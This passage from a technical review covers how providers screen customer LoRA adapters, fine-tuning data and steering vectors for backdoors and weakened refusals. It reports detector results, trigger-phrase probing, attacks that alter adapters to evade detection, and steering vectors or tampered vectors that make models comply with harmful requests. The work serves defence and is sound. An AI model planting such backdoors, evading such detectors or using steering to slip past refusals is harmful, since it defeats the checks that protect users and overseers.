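where ‖BA‖_F is the Frobenius norm and d_in and d_out are the matrix's dimensions. This is the typical size of one entry in the change. The statistic is the standard deviation of that number across all 196 changed matrices. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it had an AUC of 1.000. On the 7B version of the same model, with the same task and settings, the AUC was 0.65.

The table gives the range of the statistic in each group, in units of 10⁻⁵, with the number of adapters in brackets. The last column applies the threshold of 10.52 that worked for the 1.5B model at rank 16.

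| Model and rank | Clean | Backdoored | Flagged at 10.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 7.75–8.13 (3) | 8.29–8.55 (3) | None |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 10.24–10.52 (4) | 10.62–11.19 (30) | All backdoored, no clean |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 12.55–12.81 (3) | 13.04–13.43 (3) | All, including clean |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 5.78–6.32 (4) | 5.73–6.42 (19) | None |

A provider can easily correct for an adapter's rank by reading it from the file and using a threshold set for that rank. This works because clean and backdoored adapters remain separate at each rank.

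The 7B result is more serious, because the statistic's values for clean and backdoored adapters overlap. At 7B, the random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of it in the 7B model. Testing more clean adapters would measure the overlap more precisely but could not remove it. None of the other 18 statistics did much better. The best had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters when its threshold was high enough to pass all the clean ones.

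Even the perfect result at 1.5B is weak evidence about false positives, because it rests on only four clean adapters. A check that correctly passes all four could still have a false positive rate of up to 53%. Lelle also found four statistics that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on Llama 3.2 1B, but with only three adapters of each kind. An uninformative statistic would rank all three backdoored adapters above all three clean ones by chance 1 time in 20, and Lelle tried 19 statistics.

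Lelle's findings also conflict with the idea that backdoors produce concentrated updates. On the 1.5B model, the measures of concentration had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, and the measures of size did best. By contrast, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the least informative feature in all three of their models. The studies used different models, tasks and matrices, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. A provider shouldn't assume that backdoors have one standard signature.

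Screening should also cover matrices outside attention. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes every word-piece separately, and Lelle found that backdoors changed its matrices more than those in attention. In one 1.5B adapter, Lelle replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of one type of feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. In Africa and colleagues' survey of image adapters, about a fifth of those whose target matrices were known didn't change attention at all.

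A weight statistic can also flag a backdoor that doesn't work. Two of Lelle's 1.5B adapters had too few poisoned examples in their training data for the trigger to have any effect, yet both scored above every clean adapter. These are false positives if the provider is screening for dangerous adapters, since they are no more dangerous than clean ones, but not if it is screening for attempts to plant a backdoor.

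### Testing with probe phrases

Lelle's other detector runs the model. It places each phrase from a fixed list in front of a set of prompt injections and records r_p, the share that the adapter labels as ordinary when phrase p comes first. The main statistic is

gap = (highest r_p) − (average r_p).

A clean adapter should not respond to any of the phrases, so its gap should be close to zero. If one phrase happens to set off a backdoor, the gap is large. For example, if 19 phrases each have a rate of 1% and one has a rate of 60%, the average is 4% and the gap is 56 points. If a backdoor responds to many phrases, the gap is smaller but the average is high, so Lelle uses the average as a second statistic.

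On the 34 rank-16 adapters for the 1.5B model, the test caught all 30 backdoors without flagging a clean adapter, even when Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list but left similar phrases in it. When those were removed too, the gap caught 25 of the 30 and the average caught 26. All the misses were adapters whose backdoors worked only some of the time. The weight statistic caught all of these missed adapters, though only on this small model.

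This test carried over to other models better than the weight statistics did. Lelle applied the 1.5B model's threshold, a gap of 2.5 points, to seven adapters for the 7B model and four for Llama 3.2 1B. The test classified all 11 correctly, but only two of them were clean, and the lists again included phrases related to the trigger.

A new kind of trigger was much harder to detect. Lelle trained three more backdoored adapters on the 1.5B model with a longer trigger made of common words, and tested them with a list that contained nothing similar. Their gaps were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for a clean adapter. The usual threshold would have flagged the clean adapter and only one of the three backdoored ones. The average caught two of the three, and the third was exactly at the threshold.

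The probe test transfers between models, but it depends on the provider guessing roughly what the trigger looks like. A list that works for one model may be too narrow for another, because Qwen and Llama responded to different parts of the same trigger. A provider should use a long and varied list, keep it private, and add phrases suited to the adapter's stated purpose. The test takes little computing, since putting 20 phrases in front of 60 inputs produces 1,200 answers, and a classifier's answers are one word each.

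The low threshold could be a problem at that scale because, with 60 inputs, two wrong answers after the same phrase are enough to exceed it. A provider can reduce false alarms by testing any suspicious phrase on several hundred new inputs before acting.

Adapters for general conversation need a different measure, because their answers have no correct label. The provider could put the phrases in front of harmful requests and count how often the model then complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. As in an audit, it should subtract the base model's rate on the same inputs.

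### Backdoors of an unfamiliar kind

A provider doesn't know what kind of backdoor it will receive next, so the most relevant experiments test a detector on a kind left out of its training. The main resource for this is PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a detector. The detector passes the full product BA for the query and value matrices of every layer to a neural network, rather than a few summary statistics. For Llama-2-7B, this is about a billion numbers per adapter.

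PEFTGuard's accuracy was 98% or more on attacks it had been trained on. When Sun and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on another, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 combinations (guessing would give 50%). The AUCs were much better. In one combination, the AUC was 0.89 and the accuracy 54%. The detector still tended to score backdoored adapters higher than clean ones, but most of the scores fell on the same side of the threshold. A provider that relied on the AUC would not have noticed the failure.

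Training on several attacks made detectors much more accurate. Sun and colleagues trained on three attacks at a time, used a method that pulls adapters of the same class together, and averaged the weights of three detectors. Accuracy on the fourth attack, which was left out of training, was 90% to 95%.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) aims to do this with less computation. Attention works in parallel units called heads, 32 per layer in Llama-2-7B. Z-PEFT splits each update by head and computes 16 statistics for each head, mostly of the same kind as those above. This reduces one matrix from 16.8 million numbers to 512, which logistic regression then uses to classify the adapter.

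The table shows the detector's AUC on one attack after training it on the other three. All four attacks targeted adapters that sort news articles.

| Trigger left out of training | PEFTGuard, as Sun and colleagues trained it | PEFTGuard, 24 hours of training | Z-PEFT | Early version of the layer-21 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Rare words | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
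| Sentence structure | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

Pitzalis and colleagues report the results in the last three columns and conclude that Z-PEFT does best. But they stopped PEFTGuard's training after 24 hours and did not use its developers' method for unfamiliar attacks. With that method, PEFTGuard's average is slightly higher than Z-PEFT's. Z-PEFT's clear advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources. Its statistics for 850 training adapters took up 164 megabytes, against more than 3 terabytes for PEFTGuard's input. Computing them took 27 minutes, or about two seconds per adapter, so a host could process 10,000 uploads in under six hours.

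The early layer-21 method, a simpler version that used five statistics in total, did no better than guessing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' later version uses 20 statistics and needs all four attention matrices, so it cannot be run on PADBench, which has only two. Its performance on unfamiliar attacks is therefore unknown, but the earlier version's failure is a reason not to rely on the perfect result described above.

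Z-PEFT also did poorly on some adapters. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a wide mixture, its AUC was 0.9986 on familiar kinds but only 0.64 on one attack left out of its training. Both detectors failed on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, when they had been trained only on other variants. Z-PEFT's AUC was 0.26 and PEFTGuard's was 0, which means that PEFTGuard scored every clean adapter above every backdoored one. PEFTGuard performed well on AdaLoRA once its training included that variant. The sensible rule is to refuse any variant on which the provider hasn't calibrated its detector.

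These detectors generally worked well across adapter ranks. PEFTGuard, trained only on rank-256 adapters, was at least 96% accurate at every rank from 8 to 2048. The failure Lelle found comes from applying a fixed threshold to a raw measure of size, and a detector that learns from more of the adapter can avoid it.

An average AUC of 0.94 is less useful to a provider than it looks. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters followed two bell curves of equal width, this AUC would correspond to a detection rate of about 45% at a 1% false positive rate. With 20 backdoored adapters among 10,000 uploads, the provider would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 100. The accuracy figures that Pitzalis and colleagues give don't show how many a provider would catch, because they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a provider wouldn't know.

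All of these results concern attackers who do not try to evade the detector. Sun and colleagues altered backdoored adapters to evade PEFTGuard. At a setting where the backdoors still worked about 79% of the time, PEFTGuard missed 65% of the altered adapters.

Building a detector also takes work for each base model, because PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of its input change. Sun and colleagues reached 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200, on a familiar attack. A host with a few popular base models could do this work, but one that adds a new model every week would probably have to rely on probe phrases until each model's detector was ready.

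### A detector trained only on lawful adapters

A provider that hosts image generators can't test whether an adapter produces child sexual abuse material by generating images with it, because doing so may be unlawful. It also can't easily collect such adapters to train a detector. Africa and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, built a detector that avoids both problems.

The detector uses the direction of an adapter's strongest change and ignores its size. In the simplest case, an adapter that has learned one subject makes the change

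ΔW = γ w aᵀ, so that ΔWx = γ (aᵀx) w.

Here a determines which inputs trigger the change, w is what the change adds to the output, and γ is its strength. The leading left singular vector of ΔW, u₁, points along w regardless of γ. Africa and colleagues computed u₁ for 16 attention matrices in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and joined the results into one list of 12,480 numbers. This list carries information about what the adapter depicts, whereas the statistics in the earlier sections describe how its change is distributed.

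The detector's training set contained 300 lawful adapters, each made from synthetic pictures of faces in one apparent age group: children, youths or adults. The detector recovered the age group of new adapters with an AUC of 0.993. On 627 harmless adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, it never assigned an age group with more than 70% confidence, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of confident false alarms for such content is about 0.5%.

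The detector also worked on less obvious cases. Its estimate of how likely an adapter was to depict children rose steadily with the share of pictures of children in the training data. When the age group appeared only in response to a trigger word, the detector still identified adapters depicting children with an AUC of 0.96.

An adapter that depicts children is usually lawful, though. A publisher of picture books or a children's clothing shop might upload one. A host would have to follow a flag from this detector with further checks, perhaps with a second detector trained on lawful adult content, and neither detector would establish that the adapter combines the two kinds of content. Africa and colleagues tested only lawful stand-ins, so the detection rate on abusive adapters is unknown. They also report two moderately effective evasion methods but withhold the details. Even so, the approach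 lets a host choose which files need attention without creating or viewing an illegal image.

### Unusual adapters and weakened refusals

Africa and colleagues used the same measurements to test flagging any adapter that looks unlike the others, which needs no labelled examples of harm. This method picked out adapters for textures and scenes, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.92, but its AUC for the age adapters, the ones that mattered, was 0.49.

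The same thing could easily happen with language models. An adapter for protein sequences or a rare language might have very unusual weights and do no harm, while a backdoored customer service adapter could look much like harmless ones. Rank is no better as a sign of harm. Fewer than 2% of the image adapters in the survey had rank 128, but a customer may choose a high rank to get better results. Unusual weights are a good reason to test an adapter further, but not to reject the customer.

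An adapter that only weakens refusals needs no trigger, because it changes the model's answers to harmful requests in general. It may come from ordinary training on helpful conversations, in which case its weights would probably resemble those of any other adapter trained that way. Backdoor detectors learn to separate adapters with triggers from adapters without them, so this kind falls in the clean group. If a detector's clean training examples include such adapters, it learns to pass them.

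A provider could, in principle, also train a detector to find adapters that weaken refusals, by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests with each adapter loaded and looking for a pattern in the adapter weights that predicts the result. The studies of backdoor detectors described here did not try this. A safety evaluation measures refusals directly, and an adapter that weakens them in general will make the model answer ordinary harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Every uploaded adapter should go through a safety evaluation, even if its weights look clean. If customers can load several adapters at once, the provider also needs to test the combinations, because the changes add up and two adapters that are safe separately may not be safe together.

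### Investigating a flagged adapter

A reviewer can sometimes tell from an adapter's weights what a backdoor does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction in the update to the output matrix and listed the 20 word-pieces it favoured most. In Llama adapters trained with 5% poisoned data, the attacker's chosen response ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoned data, it was usually missing from the list. A suspicious word near the top is therefore useful evidence, but an ordinary list doesn't rule out a backdoor.

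The provider can also ask the customer for the training data and retrain the adapter itself. It would then have a file to audit. A customer who downloaded the adapter from a public site won't have the data, but signed records of the adapter's origin would help in that case.

Repair is another option for that customer. Sun and colleagues tried three methods on an adapter that classified film reviews. The best, called fine-mixing, blends the changed weights with the original ones and continues training on clean data. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% they measured without an attack. Accuracy on normal reviews fell from 96.9% to 96.1%. Preference training removed the backdoor completely but reduced accuracy to 64.6%.

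Fine-mixing needs clean examples of the adapter's task, and Sun and colleagues used 2,500 for each of the two labels. They could confirm that the repair had worked because they had planted the trigger themselves. A provider that never found the trigger can measure how much accuracy the repair lost but can't tell whether the backdoor is gone.

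## Screening custom steering vectors

A steering vector contains far fewer numbers than an adapter, and the provider's software adds it to the model. The provider can therefore measure and limit a vector in ways that would be difficult with an adapter. Since none of the large platforms described earlier accepts vectors from customers, almost all the evidence comes from researchers who steered open-weight models.

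### How people make vectors

The most common method is the one described earlier, which takes the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of texts that gave the same multiple-choice question with different answer letters. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, but any unintended difference between the sets ends up in v. If the polite texts are also longer than the rude ones, the "politeness" vector will push the model towards long answers too.

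Other vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. If h has d numbers and the dictionary has m directions, with m much larger than d, the network computes

z = TopK(W_eᵀh) and ĥ = W_d z.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Each of the m entries in z is called a feature. Because so few are active at once, many features respond to something recognisable, such as Python code, and people label them by looking at the texts that activate them. To steer with a feature, the software uses that feature's column of W_d as v.

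### Why a label is not enough

A feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is normally active. Steering forces it on in every text, which can have effects that the label doesn't suggest.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from an autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the model. Without steering, the model refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made it comply with at least one request. The worst, whose label was about modal verbs, made it comply with 35. Other features with high counts were labeled "providing a list of options" and "brand identity".

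The 817 figure is probably somewhat high. When people checked 100 answers that the automatic judge had called harmful, six were harmless. At that error rate, about a quarter of the features would have at least one wrongly flagged answer. The number of features that broke five or more requests is less sensitive to these errors. The paper gives that number as 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption, but 353 fits better with the researchers' other results.

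Vectors made from contrasting texts can mislead in the same way. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a vector meant to stop Llama 3 8B from agreeing with users just to please them also reduced agreement with correct statements, although it had passed a test of its intended effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made models harder to jailbreak, while one for openness generally made them easier to jailbreak. A reviewer who approved vectors based on their names would probably have got both wrong.

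### How much steering weakens refusals

Korznikov and colleagues also steered with random directions, which have no meaning. They report that this raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Across all 100 requests, the average was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The autoencoder features also averaged 4.6% on Llama, so features that sounded harmless raised compliance about as much as random directions did. Compliance varied widely by subject. Llama complied with 13% of requests about fraud but only 0.1% of those for sexual content.

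Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested nine behaviour vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using plain harmful requests and two simple jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around refusals). Depending on the vector, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were usually below 15 points for plain requests and much larger with a jailbreak. General-knowledge scores mostly moved by less than 5 points, so a provider that checked only whether the model still worked would have noticed little change.

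*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for screening honest customers' vectors. It tested vectors made for two ordinary business purposes on 400 harmful requests. One vector was meant to stop a model refusing innocent requests. On Llama 3 8B, it cut those refusals from 2% to 0% but raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The other was meant to make models answer in JSON, a format that software can read. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

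All these results come from open models that are small by 2026 standards, and mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effect on the largest commercial models is unknown. Larger size may not protect a model, because within the Qwen family, Li, Fastowski and colleagues generally saw bigger changes under jailbreaks in the larger models.

### Limiting the size of the push

The simplest check compares the length of αv with the average length of the model's activations at the same layer, μ:

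c = ‖αv‖ / μ.

The provider should compute c from the product αv. A limit on α alone doesn't limit the steering, because a customer can make v ten times longer and α ten times smaller and get the same product. If v is perpendicular to h, steering makes the activation √(1 + c²) times as long and rotates it by arctan c. At c = 0.75, the activation becomes 1.25 times as long and rotates by about 37 degrees.

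Limiting a vector's strength to the point where the model starts to get worse at ordinary tasks doesn't keep the model safe. Korznikov and colleagues put that point at about 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen and Falcon, another family of open models, and they used these same strengths to get the average compliance rates above.

Lowering the limit on steering strength would help, though it is unclear how far it would have to drop. When steered with autoencoder features, Llama complied with a single request for bomb-making instructions 1% of the time at c = 0.75 and 0.2% at c = 0.5. Harm doesn't always rise with strength. With random directions, Falcon3 7B complied with that request most often at c = 0.75 (3% of the time) and less often at higher strengths, because its answers turned into nonsense. Llama's rate kept rising and reached 18% at c = 2, above the range that the researchers give in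 their summary.

The provider can also restrict which layers customers can steer. In the same experiment, random steering did much more damage in Llama's early and middle layers than in its late ones. But allowing only late layers would also limit useful steering, because researchers usually steer in the middle of a model or somewhat after it, where they find vectors work best.

### Comparing a vector with the refusal direction

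Another check also requires no generated text. Researchers can estimate a refusal direction r by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding r tends to make the model refuse, and removing it tends to make the model comply. A provider could compute the cosine similarity of v and r, the measure used earlier for gradients,

cos(v, r) = v·r / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

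and reject vectors for which it is strongly negative, because they point away from refusal. The disagreement is over how much harm such a rule would prevent.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues think that overlap with r is the main reason vectors affect safety. For each model, they tested how well the cosine predicted a vector's effect on the rate of harmful answers. They then removed the overlap by replacing v with

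v − (v·r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and measured the effect again. The table gives the share of the variation between vectors that the cosine explained, and how much smaller the average effect was without the overlap.

| Model | Explained, plain requests | Explained, first jailbreak | Explained, second jailbreak | Reduction after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% | 11% |
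| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% | 19% |

The 2% is probably not a serious exception, because the first jailbreak's success rate on that model moved by only 1.4 points on average, which left little to explain. The last column is a bigger problem for the theory. Removing the overlap with r prevented a quarter of the damage at best, but it should have prevented most of it if the overlap were the main cause. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the part that was removed. The cosine might also be correlated with some other property of the vectors that matters more. Each percentage in the middle columns is based on only nine vectors, which makes it hard to tell.

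Korznikov and colleagues reject overlap with a refusal direction as the main explanation for their results. The average cosine between their 30 most damaging features and a refusal direction was 0.027, which is close to perpendicular. The random vectors are stronger evidence, because 387 of 1,000 broke at least five requests, while fewer than one in 1,000 would have a cosine below −0.05 with any fixed direction. In d dimensions, that cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B has 4096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 1/64, or 0.016.

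This argument may have a gap, because the push along r depends on strength as well as the cosine. At c = 0.75, a typical random vector moves the activations along r by about 1.2% of their average length (0.75/64), which might be enough to break a request that the model only just refuses. But a vector that pushed against refusal in general should break requests of many kinds. Korznikov and colleagues found instead that a vector that broke a request in one category was often hardly more likely than average to break one in another.

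Both groups may be right about the vectors they tested, since behaviour vectors can overlap substantially with the refusal direction, whereas random vectors and most autoencoder features barely do. A cosine check would catch many of the worst vectors if the first group's view holds generally, but would miss almost all of them if the second's does. For a random vector in 4096 dimensions, a cosine limit of 0.10 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so all 387 would have passed.

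The newest evidence favours the sceptics. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering towards each of about 50 behaviours changed 67 behaviours in three open models. The similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that two behaviours often have opposite effects on each other. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on refusals in the expected way. Both this study and the one by Li, Fastowski and colleagues included Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of models can't fully explain their conflicting results.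 The two studies did use different layers and requests.

A provider that uses the check anyway has to decide which refusal direction to compare against. The usual direction is fairly stable across prompt sets. *RAS* (2026) computed it from five different sets for a Llama model and found an average cosine of 0.94 between them. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 refusal directions and found that after the main safety direction was removed, three models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in some other categories. It would make sense to measure how much of v lies in the space spanned by several such directions. With 11 directions in 4096 dimensions, a random vector would have about 5% of its length in that space (√(11/4096)), so the limit has to be well above 5%.

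The check seems most useful against deliberate tampering. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a vector made from a tampered data set can match its published data exactly and still produce harmful answers to 20% to 55% of harmful requests. Recomputing the vector from the customer's source texts is therefore not enough. A size limit would not have helped much either, since seven of the eight tampered vectors had roughly normal lengths. Removing the vectors' overlap with refusal eliminated 82% of the extra harm on average and hardly changed their effect on harmless requests. In one case, the researchers also tested a cosine limit of 0.10 against an attacker who knew about it, and only 3% of the extra harm remained.

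The cosine check can miss harmful vectors. One of their untampered vectors, meant to make Gemma 2 2B write in lower case, led to harmful answers to 25% of harmful requests, even though its cosine with the refusal direction was at most 0.10 in absolute value. A provider can reasonably use the cosine to reject a vector or to remove the overlap, but it should never accept a vector because its cosine is close to zero.

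### Testing the steered model

Screening customers' vectors is still largely a proposal. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source steering libraries and platforms for sharing vectors, and found no digital signatures, file hash checks or monitoring for abnormal activations. The procedure below is based on existing research, but its detection rate on real customers' vectors is unknown.

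The provider should accept only a plain list of numbers, a layer and a strength, and no code. Some legitimate methods need more. The JSON vector, for example, used a strength that the software recalculated for each word-piece from the current activations. If the provider wants to allow such a rule, it should write the code itself and test the vector with the rule in place.

The provider should then run a safety evaluation, designed like the ones for fine-tuned models, on the exact configuration it will serve, including which tokens the software steers. Aidakhmetov and colleagues usually steered only the prompt. When they also steered the generated text at the same strength, Llama got stuck repeating itself. Xiong and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

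If customers can adjust the strength, the provider has to test the whole permitted range. Testing only the maximum could miss a larger effect on safety at a middle strength, as with Falcon. Negative strengths also need testing, because Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on safety. A vector that makes jailbreaks harder at +1.5 may make them easier at −1.5. Testing five strengths with 330 requests each requires 1,650 answers. If a customer needs only one strength, the provider can fix the vector at that strength and test it with 330 answers, four fifths fewer.

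By testing a steering vector on several hundred varied harmful requests, a provider can measure well enough how often the model complies, however those failures are scattered, though it can't show that the model will refuse every such request. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that systematic screening is practically infeasible because each vector makes the model comply with a different handful of requests. That seems too pessimistic, but their result does rule out very small tests and tests that cover only one subject. If a vector makes the model comply with 5 of 100 harmful requests, a random sample of 20 would miss all five 32% of the time.

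The test should include some jailbreaks as well as plain requests, because Li, Fastowski and colleagues saw the biggest changes with jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues found something similar with an automated jailbreak method, which succeeded on 77% of requests to the original Llama 2 7B and on 95% with the compliance vector. A provider that tested only plain requests could seriously underestimate what a determined user would get from the model.

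Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changes the model's word choices most in the first few word-pieces of a reply, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to help. A provider could therefore run a quick preliminary check by comparing how likely the model is, with and without the vector, to open with a refusal. This check can't replace reading whole answers. When Korznikov and colleagues applied the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public steering service, using the default settings, and asked for a scam email, the model first said that it wouldn't write one and then wrote it.

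Counting refusals can also mislead in the other direction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature cut refusals almost to zero on both safe and unsafe requests, and attributes this to a general disruption of the model. The judge should therefore sort answers into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and nonsense.

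### Looking for other side effects

A vector can leave refusals unchanged and still alter the model in ways a customer or provider would object to. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the average vector had significant effects on 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. Random directions had almost none, shifting scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale. This is consistent with the results on random steering and refusals, because a few harmful answers can have little effect on an average over mostly ordinary requests.

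*SteeringSafety* (2025) found that social behaviours, including flattery and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable. A provider should also test for some of these, particularly when the vector will run in a shopping or advice service. Testing in the customer's language also matters here. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors made from English examples on prompts in four other languages. The intended effect often carried over, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

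Testing every vector for 67 behaviours would be expensive. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers per model for their full set of measurements, so they developed a forecast that requires no steering at all. From one to two thousand ordinary answers, they fitted a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steering layer, and a probe p_j that recognises behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted side effect of v on behaviour j is

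(Wv) · p_j.

The forecast got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked as largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. That is accurate enough to help choose which behaviours to test, but much too inaccurate for approving a vector. The forecast was also worse at finding the largest effects than a simple list of the behaviours that steering usually disturbs most, which a provider could compile from its earlier tests. For autoencoder features, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) proposes a warning sign that takes even less computation. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary may be more likely to have side effects, so a safety team could examine those first.

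### Offering a tested menu

A provider can avoid much of this work by offering a menu of vectors that it has tested, each at a fixed layer and a few fixed strengths. Testing 50 vectors at three strengths with 330 requests each produces 49,500 answers. The provider runs these tests once for each base model, however many customers use the menu. Korznikov and colleagues collected 100,000 answers in their test of 1,000 features, so the scale is realistic.

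A menu's safety comes from testing the features on it. Goodfire's service already let customers choose from labelled features, including "brand identity". A provider could start with the 183 features that broke none of the 100 requests, but by the 3/n rule, each could still fail on up to 3% of similar requests. Some will have passed by luck, so the provider should test its chosen features again on new requests before offering them.

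As with adapters, customers should be able to combine vectors only if the provider has tested the combination. A menu of 50 vectors has 1,225 possible pairs, before counting different strengths or any adapter loaded with them. The provider would also have to repeat the tests, and probably make new vectors, each time it changed the base model.

A menu won't suit a customer who wants something unusual, such as the voice of a particular brand. If that customer's own vector fails the safety test, the provider can suggest a repair. Xiong and colleagues got better results when they included harmful requests in the data for their compliance vector, though they call this work preliminary. The customer may not need a vector. Yang and colleagues compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour on two small Gemma models, and no steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without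 also causing more side effects. A prompt also doesn't edit the model's activations directly, and reviewers can read it.

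## Combining the checks, setting thresholds and watching use

Every check described so far misses some harmful modifications, so a provider needs several checks. It also needs to monitor modifications after release and be able to withdraw them, to deal with harmful ones that pass every check.

### One route for each kind of modification

The cheapest checks should run first, so that the provider can return a malformed file or an unsupported adapter to the customer before paying for training or testing. Each step in the table generally costs more than the one above it. For fine-tuning data, training comes after the quick scores and before the tests.

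| Step | Fine-tuning data | LoRA adapter | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | File format, size, training settings | File format, rank, permitted matrices, exact base model | Plain numbers, permitted layer, maximum strength |
| Quick scores | Content filter | Weight statistics, if calibrated for this base model | Overlap with refusal directions |
| Tests of the changed model | Safety evaluation | Safety evaluation and probe phrases | Safety evaluation across the permitted strengths |
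| Closer investigation | Auditing agent that reads the file and questions the model | Audit of the training data, if the customer has it | Tests for side effects |

A modification that passes a lightweight check should still go through the more intensive ones. Companies that monitor chat traffic often skip the intensive checks for exchanges that pass the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Anthropic's Claude models in which a lightweight probe scores every exchange and sends only about 5.5% of them to a more intensive classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same principle of saving heavier computation for ambiguous cases. But the second classifier receives only what the first one flags, as *Exstill* (2026) points out, so the first has to flag nearly everything harmful. No lightweight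 check on modifications is that good. OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of Egler and colleagues' eight attack files, so a provider that audited only flagged files would have let those through.

On each route, the provider accepts the modification, refuses it or sends it to a person. It can safely refuse automatically when a file breaks a fixed rule or copies a file that a reviewer has already refused. It can also block a model that clearly exceeds the limit in the safety evaluation, but should suggest a repair to the customer, since the damage may be accidental. A high score from a filter, a weight detector or an auditing agent is weaker evidence, so a person should review the job. The provider accepts a modification only when every required check has run without raising an alarm, so a job waits if a check crashes.

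### From error rates to review hours

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, of which 20 are harmful. These numbers are illustrative, because no provider publishes the real ones. An auditing agent examines every job, with the 56.2% detection rate and 1% false positive rate from the audit study described earlier. It catches about 11 of the harmful jobs, misses about 9, and flags about 100 harmless ones, so only about a tenth of its flags are correct.

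The same result follows from multiplying the odds that a job is harmful by the ratio of the two rates:

(20 / 9,980) × (56.2 / 1) = 0.113,

or about one harmful job for every nine harmless ones. If the provider refused every flagged job automatically, it would turn away about nine honest customers for each dishonest one.

If a reviewer needs 45 minutes for each flagged job, 111 flags take about 83 hours a month. That is about five flags and four hours of review per working day, so one person could normally decide each case by the end of the next working day. The other 99% of harmless jobs would wait only for the automatic checks. If false alarms are independent, a business that submits 20 jobs a month would still have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm that month (1 − 0.99²⁰).

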